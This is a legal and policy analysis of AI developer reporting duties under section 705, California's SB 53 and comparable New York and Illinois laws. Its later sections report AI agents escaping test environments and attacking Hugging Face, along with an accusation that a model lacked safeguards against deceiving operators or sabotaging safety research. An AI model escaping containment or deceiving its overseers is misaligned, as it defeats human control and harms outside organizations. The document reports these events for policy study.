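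SB 53 influences a company's conduct mainly by requiring it to follow its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to have outside experts test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test to release a model sooner, it has broken SB 53 even though no California law required the test. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break.

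A developer that skipped an outside test it had promised could also argue that it had already dropped the test from its framework when it released the model, because SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change. The attorney general would then have to prove, probably from internal records, that the company had not changed its framework.

The attorney general has an easier task than a federal prosecutor. In an ordinary civil suit, the state has to show only that a violation was more likely than not, and SB 53 does not require the violation to be willful. A developer that forgets to send a quarterly summary violates the law, although a judge would probably set the penalty well below the maximum.

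Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. If that office lacks the interest or the staff, a local prosecutor or an injured member of the public cannot collect it instead. A president who loses interest in a federal reporting demand can end its enforcement, because the U.S. Attorney General serves at the president's pleasure, but cannot order the elected attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois to drop a case.

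SB 53 requires developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. The attorney general might be able to use California's unfair competition law against these smaller developers. That law lets a court stop any unlawful business practice and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and SB 53 expressly leaves remedies under existing law in place. A smaller developer could argue that the legislature chose not to penalize companies of its size.

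### New York, Illinois and the cost of a repeat violation

New York's penalty clause covers the same four kinds of violation, but with a higher limit for repeat offenders. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act had set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's legislators had similarly lowered SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes in New York's revised law "modest".

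New York has a second penalty, which applies to the disclosure statement that large developers must file. After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office that administers the law can impose $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information (New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026)). It can also collect any unpaid share of the office's running costs. The office does not have to go to court for this money, so the fine may be easier to collect than a much larger penalty that requires a lawsuit.

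In SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly adopted New York's penalty limits and daily fine and added a fifth violation, failing to have the required independent audit. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, and both laws bar private suits over violations.

### SB 1047's percentage of training cost

The final text of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have allowed a penalty for a first violation of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for each later violation. A court would have calculated that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training.

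Those percentages applied only to violations on or after January 1, 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Wiener added the condition about harm or imminent danger in August 2024, after developers objected that they could face large penalties before anything had gone wrong. The same amendments removed the bill's criminal penalties for perjury.

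SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek other remedies, including damages and injunctions. An injunction would have mattered most before any harm occurred, because the state could have asked a judge to stop a developer that had no safety protocol. SB 53 has no such provision for developers who fail to report, so a California official who wanted a court to make a company publish its framework would probably have to rely on the unfair competition law.

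### How a government would find out

Anyone can check a company's website for a missing safety framework. An unreported incident inside a laboratory, or a test the company promised but never ran, is much harder to detect. Officials would normally learn of these from an employee, an auditor or documents they had forced the company to produce.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and members of the public may also report incidents to it, but the law gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand records. The attorney general has broader investigative powers under California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments subpoena witnesses and documents when investigating suspected violations. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it for contempt. Developers must keep unredacted versions of what they publish,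 which makes these subpoenas more useful.

New York's attorney general has similar subpoena powers over repeated or persistent illegality in business, and can ask a court to stop it. A judge could therefore bar a company from operating a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement, an order that would cost the company far more than $1,000 a day. Under New York General Business Law Section 1422, the state's AI office must consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, but does not have to send them.

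#### Whistleblowers

California gives the strongest protection to employees who report a developer. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

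If a developer fires a safety researcher two weeks after she tells the attorney general that it skipped a promised test, she can sue. The law firm Steptoe notes that this is the only private right of action in SB 53. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. An employer whose only evidence was a vague complaint about performance would probably not meet that demanding standard.

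If an employee sues, a court can grant a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and share the reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. A director who received a report would find it hard to claim later that nobody knew of the violation.

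These protections exclude many people with useful knowledge. The legislature dropped contractors from them, although companies may hire outsiders to red-team their models. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety is not covered either, and would have to use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law.

New York removed the whistleblower section when it rewrote the RAISE Act, but employees there still have the state's general protections. Illinois copied most of California's rules and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. But it left out the higher burden of proof for employers and the provision on lawyers' fees, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's existing Whistleblower Act. Section 705 has no whistleblower protections of its own.

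#### Audits

Only Illinois will require audits, starting in 2028. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The attorney general receives a redacted copy of the report.

An audit that found a broken commitment would help the attorney general build a lawsuit. But the company can limit what the auditor copies or takes away, and the state can obtain only the redacted report through the audit provisions. To see the rest, it would need a subpoena or the company's cooperation. The company also pays its auditor, and a firm that wants to be hired again may be reluctant to say that a departure from the company's commitments is material.

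### A developer that files nothing for a year

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It releases the model and, for a full year in which every duty applies, publishes nothing and sends nothing to any government. Every quarter, it assesses the risks of using the model internally, and no safety incident occurs.

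The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the state laws do not explain. One reasonable assumption is that each missing document counts as one violation, however long it stays missing. The developer owes California six documents: a framework, a transparency report and four quarterly summaries. New York's disclosure statement brings the count to seven, and the missing audit in Illinois brings it to eight. The penalty reaches the maximum in New York and Illinois only if every violation after the first also counts as a later violation, even when the attorney general brings them all in the same lawsuit.

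For section 705, the table shows a single ignored survey and the four quarterly notices that the Commerce Department's rule would have required if it had become final, on the assumption that each omission was a separate willful offense.

| Instrument | Calculation | Maximum | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705, one survey | 1 × $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.005% |
| Section 705, proposed rule | 4 × $10,000 | $40,000 | 0.02% |
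| The same, with H.R. 7688's fine | 4 × $100,000 | $400,000 | 0.2% |
| SB 53 | 6 × $1 million | $6 million | 3% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million + 6 × $3 million + 365 × $1,000 | $19.4 million | 9.7% |
| SB 315 | $1 million + 7 × $3 million + 365 × $1,000 | $22.4 million | 11.2% |
| SB 1047, no harm or imminent danger | Percentage penalty does not apply | $0 | 0% |
| SB 1047, first violation with harm | 10% × $200 million | $20 million | 10% |

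The federal rows do not include prison or contempt. If the general statute on criminal fines applied, the company's maximum fine for four missed notices would be $800,000, or 0.4 percent of the training cost. The New York and Illinois rows do not include the developer's share of each regulator's costs.

The state totals depend on how violations are counted. If a court treated a failure to report for the whole year as one violation, SB 53's maximum would fall to $1 million, and New York's and Illinois's to about $1.4 million each, including the daily fine. If a violation counted as "subsequent" only when it followed an earlier judgment, the maximum would be about $7.4 million in New York and $8.4 million in Illinois.

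An attorney general might argue that each day without a framework is a new violation, which would raise SB 53's maximum penalty to $365 million over a year. That argument seems weak because SB 53 does not mention daily penalties, while New York and Illinois expressly set daily fines, though only for the disclosure statement.

Two changes to the example produce odd results. If the developer had never assessed the risks of internal use, it would have had no summaries to send, and its exposure under SB 53 would fall from $6 million to $2 million. If its revenue were $400 million, it would owe nothing under the penalty clauses of any of the three state laws, even though it had spent just as much on the model. Section 705 covers any person, regardless of revenue.

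### Whether the penalties would change a company's decision

A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and 0.02 percent for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A company that thought publishing its framework would expose it to lawsuits, or show a competitor how it tests its models, might well prefer to pay the penalty. The state would gain little from the money, since California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on the law and would need two maximum penalties a year to cover its costs.

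Still, ignoring the law might be harder than it looks from the penalty amounts alone. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, and customers and insurers could read the complaint. The company would also have to hand over internal documents about its safety work, which people suing it for other reasons would want to see. And it would have to defend refusing to do something that its main competitors were already doing and that costs little compared with a $200 million training run.

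Criminal liability can extend to individuals, so a chief executive whose company can easily pay a $10,000 fine may still worry about a year in prison or a criminal record, and would probably want outside lawyers to approve any refusal to comply. A conviction could also threaten the company's federal contracts, because agencies may exclude contractors for offenses that show a lack of business integrity. That risk would matter more to a developer that sells to the Pentagon than to one with only private customers.

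The threat of prosecution would be less convincing against a developer with a serious legal objection. Its executives could say they had acted on legal advice, and the Justice Department might not want to risk an acquittal. The more realistic danger would be a court order followed by daily contempt fines, since a judge can keep raising the fines until the company complies.

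## How long each basis lasted and what it produced

Biden's reporting demands lasted less than 15 months from the day he signed the order, and Trump ended them on his first day in office. In early December 2026, SB 53 was in its twelfth month and had not been repealed, blocked or preempted. The two are still close in duration and differ more in what it takes to end them. Counting from the first federal deadline, January 28, 2024, developers were subject to the federal demands for 358 days, which SB 53 will match around December 25.

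### The survey of January 2024

In late January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department was using the Act to make companies report when they trained a new large language model and share their safety results. The White House confirmed this a few days later. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that September, it described the January survey as a pilot.

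The fullest public account of the companies' answers is one sentence in a White House fact sheet for the order's first anniversary. According to that sentence, companies had told the department about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. It does not mention the protection of training runs or the possession of model weights, which section 4.2 also required companies to report.

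The department did not publish how many companies answered, which ones they were, or what it learned. That was unusual for an industrial base survey. The bureau's study of counterfeit electronics, for example, ended with a public assessment that combined the companies' answers. Combining answers protects companies less when only a handful reply, so the department had some reason not to publish. But outsiders cannot tell whether the reports changed any government decision.

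The red-team results were probably also hard to compare. NIST's testing guidance was not due until late July 2024, so companies answering the first survey described tests they had designed themselves.

### How Trump ended the demands in a day

Public comments on the proposed rule closed in October 2024, and the department did not finish the rule in the roughly three months left before the change of administration. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

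Trump could end the reporting requirement without a vote or public notice because Congress had never mandated the reports. Section 705 allows a president to collect information but does not require him to. Section 4.2 was a president's instruction to his Secretary of Commerce, which a later president could withdraw.

A final rule would have lasted a little longer. Section 709 of the Act generally requires officials to publish a regulation and take comments for at least 30 days, and a repeal would have had to follow the same steps. Companies would still have owed quarterly notices during that time, but the bureau could have stopped sending follow-up questions, and the Justice Department could have declined to sue companies that did not report.

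The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could revive the demands about as fast as Biden created them, in roughly 90 days. That president might not need a new order on AI, because Obama's 2012 delegation of the information-gathering power and the bureau's survey regulations do not depend on the 2023 order. The department could use them to send developers a questionnaire. Developers could then raise every objection they had in 2024, since no court ruled on them.

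The Trump administration has dealt with developers by other means. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls its current arrangement a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration had not released the underlying framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. Officials can change an unpublished framework even more easily than Trump could revoke Biden's published order.

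### The Act's expiry date

A president can also require the reports under the Act only while it is in force. Congress has put a time limit on the Act since 1950 and has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). On average, that is about one renewal every 17 months. Some renewals lasted much longer, including the one enacted in 2018, which ran until September 30, 2025.

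Congress missed that date. The Act's main powers lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, and returned about six weeks later when a funding law extended them to January 30, 2026. Two more short extensions followed:

- In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act moved the date to September 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.
- In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that runs to December 11, 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the expiring authorities it extends.

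As of early December 2026, Congress had not acted again. On December 1, IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law and that negotiators had not agreed on another stopgap. One of their main disputes, unrelated to industrial surveys, was whether to restrict money for offensive operations against Iran.

Another short extension seems likely. Senator Mike Rounds expects a stopgap until February or March, and the administration has reportedly suggested March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap would keep the Act in force only if Congress also included it among the authorities it extends, as it did in September.

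Congress could also reauthorize the Defense Production Act through the annual defense authorization act, as it has before. The House passed its version of that bill in July 2026, but the Senate failed to bring its own to the floor. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that Congress has passed the bill for 65 years in a row, which gives its leaders a strong incentive to pass it again.

Few members of Congress want the Act to disappear. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved with no opposing votes, would extend it to September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act is at risk of lapsing because Congress tends to attach its extension to bills that stall for other reasons. A company planning compliance several years ahead would have little idea how long a duty under section 705 would last.

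### What a lapse does to section 705

Congress exempted four sections of the Act from the expiry date, but not Section 705. The exempt sections cover a limit on wage and price controls, legal protection for companies that obey orders under the Act, voluntary agreements with industry, and reviews of foreign investment.

Section 705 gives the president the power to demand information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". This could mean that officials may keep demanding information for two years after the Act lapses. But Congress listed the sections that survive a lapse and left out section 705, so the two-year allowance may expire with the rest of Title VII. The first reading is probably better, because the two-year phrase can only apply once the Act has expired, and courts avoid interpretations that leave a phrase with no effect.

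Even so, the allowance would not help much with AI. A demand must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and during a lapse officials cannot issue new priority orders or make new Title III loans. They could easily justify questions about existing contracts or past violations, but would struggle to justify a new study of AI developers meant to inform decisions they no longer had the power to make.

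If the Commerce Department's proposed rule had been in force, a quarterly notice would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse, and a developer could have argued that it owed nothing until Congress renewed the Act. A developer could make the same argument about a notice due under the rule on January 15, 2027, if the Act lapses on December 11, 2026 and Congress takes more than five weeks to renew it.

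Under a general federal statute, penalties already incurred under a temporary law still apply after it expires, so a lapse would not excuse an earlier refusal.

The Act's longest recent lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered all the fighting in the Gulf War. President George H.W. Bush relied on other statutes to give military orders priority, so Title I had substitutes. It is harder to name a substitute for section 705 that would reach a company with no defense contracts.

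### The frameworks that developers published

SB 53 has produced public documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also had public safety frameworks by then.

Because most of these companies had published some version voluntarily, the law mainly made their commitments enforceable and required them to cover subjects they might have preferred to leave out.

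SB 53 does not require the state to publish a list of large frontier developers. Outsiders can see which companies have published a framework, but they may not be able to tell which others should have, because a company's revenue and training compute may be private.

The quality of the frameworks is also unsettled. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California, in implementing SB 53, was still deciding, among other things, how detailed a framework should be and even which companies the law should cover.

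### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's AI safety law was less than six weeks old when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of violating it. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the accusation concerned OpenAI's latest coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and could expose the company to millions of dollars in penalties.

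OpenAI had put the model in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required models in that category to have safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and its tests suggested this model could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

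SB 53 let the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, and gave the attorney general power to act. But the law lets companies write their own standards, and OpenAI's best defense was that the promise in its framework was unclear. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the framework meant what the Midas Project said it did.

The attorney general has not publicly acted on the accusation. California generally allows one year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to the state, and SB 53 does not set a longer period. If that limit applies, the deadline to seek a penalty over the February release would be in February 2027.

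### The Hugging Face attack and the incident reports

SB 53 made the Office of Emergency Services responsible for a system through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents, as the Governor of California (2025) announced when he signed it. The office must also give large developers a confidential way to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. It must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public.

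The most prominent AI incident of the year, in July 2026, fell outside this system. OpenAI was testing models internally when agents running on them escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to the state, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face alerted it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after.

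None of these incidents triggered a duty to report under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relied on Politico's reporting. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The attorney general could argue that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, which is a separate category, but he would have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

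In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposal defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face attack fairly well. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and the state was still considering broader incident reporting in November.

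#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California used its general powers to investigate the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

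On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53. As of early December 2026, Bonta appears not to have brought any case under SB 53's penalty clause. SB 53 could still matter in the OpenAI case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over a business practice that violates another statute.

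Bonta's allegation in the complaint that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies closely resembles an SB 53 violation. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, SB 53 would allow a penalty for breaking them. He probably preferred the older laws because he wants a court to order changes at the company, and SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its commitments.

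The investigation also gave the state information that it had not received through incident reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

The subpoenas also did not work as well as Bonta wanted. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered them with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court has not yet decided which account is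 right.

Biden's demands might have revealed the problem earlier, because the Commerce Department's proposed questions covered cybersecurity and red-team results and could have covered earlier escapes. But section 4.2 did not require companies to report incidents, and a quarterly questionnaire would have been a slow way to learn of an attack that lasted less than three days.

### What California will publish in January 2027

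The incident reports and risk summaries are confidential, so the public does not know how many the state received in 2026. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI sent summaries about the models that attacked Hugging Face or, if so, whether those summaries mentioned weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

The law requires some general information to come out. Starting on January 1, 2027, state agencies owe three annual reports:

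- The Office of Emergency Services must report anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers.
- The Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, such as the computing threshold.

The first of these may be hard to interpret. If the office reports no incidents, that could mean nothing serious happened, a company failed to report something, or the definition excluded what happened. The Hugging Face attack makes the last explanation plausible. If the office reports one or two incidents, it may have to leave out most details to avoid identifying the company.

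California's reports will still give the public more information than the federal government published about its survey. State law requires the reports every year, while Biden's order did not require the Commerce Department to publish anything.

### The audit laws and the November recommendations

California has since started to add the independent checks that legislators removed from SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

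The two California laws regulate the people who do the checking, but probably neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Two months later, Newsom's advisers recommended making audits compulsory, among other changes.

Newsom had asked for those recommendations in an executive order that September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he issued it in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents and that it revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047. The state consulted four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

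The recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main ones. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of letting each company choose its own, as SB 53 does. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

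CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals that bear directly on reporting:

- Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- They would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
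- The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer choose who evaluates them.

The last proposal responds to a problem auditors describe. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

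Stronger rules could be harder to defend in court. One of California's best defenses of SB 53 against a Commerce Clause challenge is that the law imposes only a light burden. An order to shut down a model would affect users in every state, so a developer could show a much larger burden on interstate trade. However, a free speech objection to such an order would be weaker than one to SB 53's requirement to publish risk assessments.

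### How each could end

The federal demands lasted only as long as the president wanted them and Congress kept renewing the Act. SB 53 has no expiry date, so it stays in force unless the legislature repeals it, Congress preempts it or a court strikes it down.

| Basis | What could end it | Who would have to act | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 demands | Revocation | The president alone | Trump revoked them on January 20, 2025 |
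| Section 705 demands | Lapse of the Act | Nobody; Congress only has to miss the date | Lapsed in October and November 2025; next date December 11, 2026 |
| SB 53 | Repeal | Both chambers of the legislature and the governor | No serious attempt; the governor-elect wants stronger rules |
| SB 53 | Injunction | A judge, if a company or the Justice Department sues | No known suit against SB 53 |
| SB 53 | Preemption | Congress and the president, or an agency with authority from Congress | No federal statute |

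Reporting under section 705 depends more on officials' continued interest than reporting under SB 53 does. If the Commerce Department stops sending surveys, companies have nothing to answer. Under SB 53, developers still have to publish their frameworks even if California's attorney general stops enforcing the law, and journalists and rival companies can see who has not. A later attorney general could resume enforcement, although the one-year limit would probably bar penalties for older violations.

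An injunction would probably do less damage than Trump's revocation, which removed everything in section 4.2 at once, because a judge could block only one duty.

The companies with the most to gain from a lawsuit have mostly not wanted one. OpenAI now calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Repealing California's law would also leave New York's and Illinois's in place from January 2027, and other states may follow. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and they think states may move faster than Congress.

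Preemption is the most serious threat to SB 53, because one act of Congress could displace all three state laws. It could matter even more for California's future legislation. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act's bar on new state duties might spare SB 53, but it would stop California from adding audit or reporting duties once the Act took effect.
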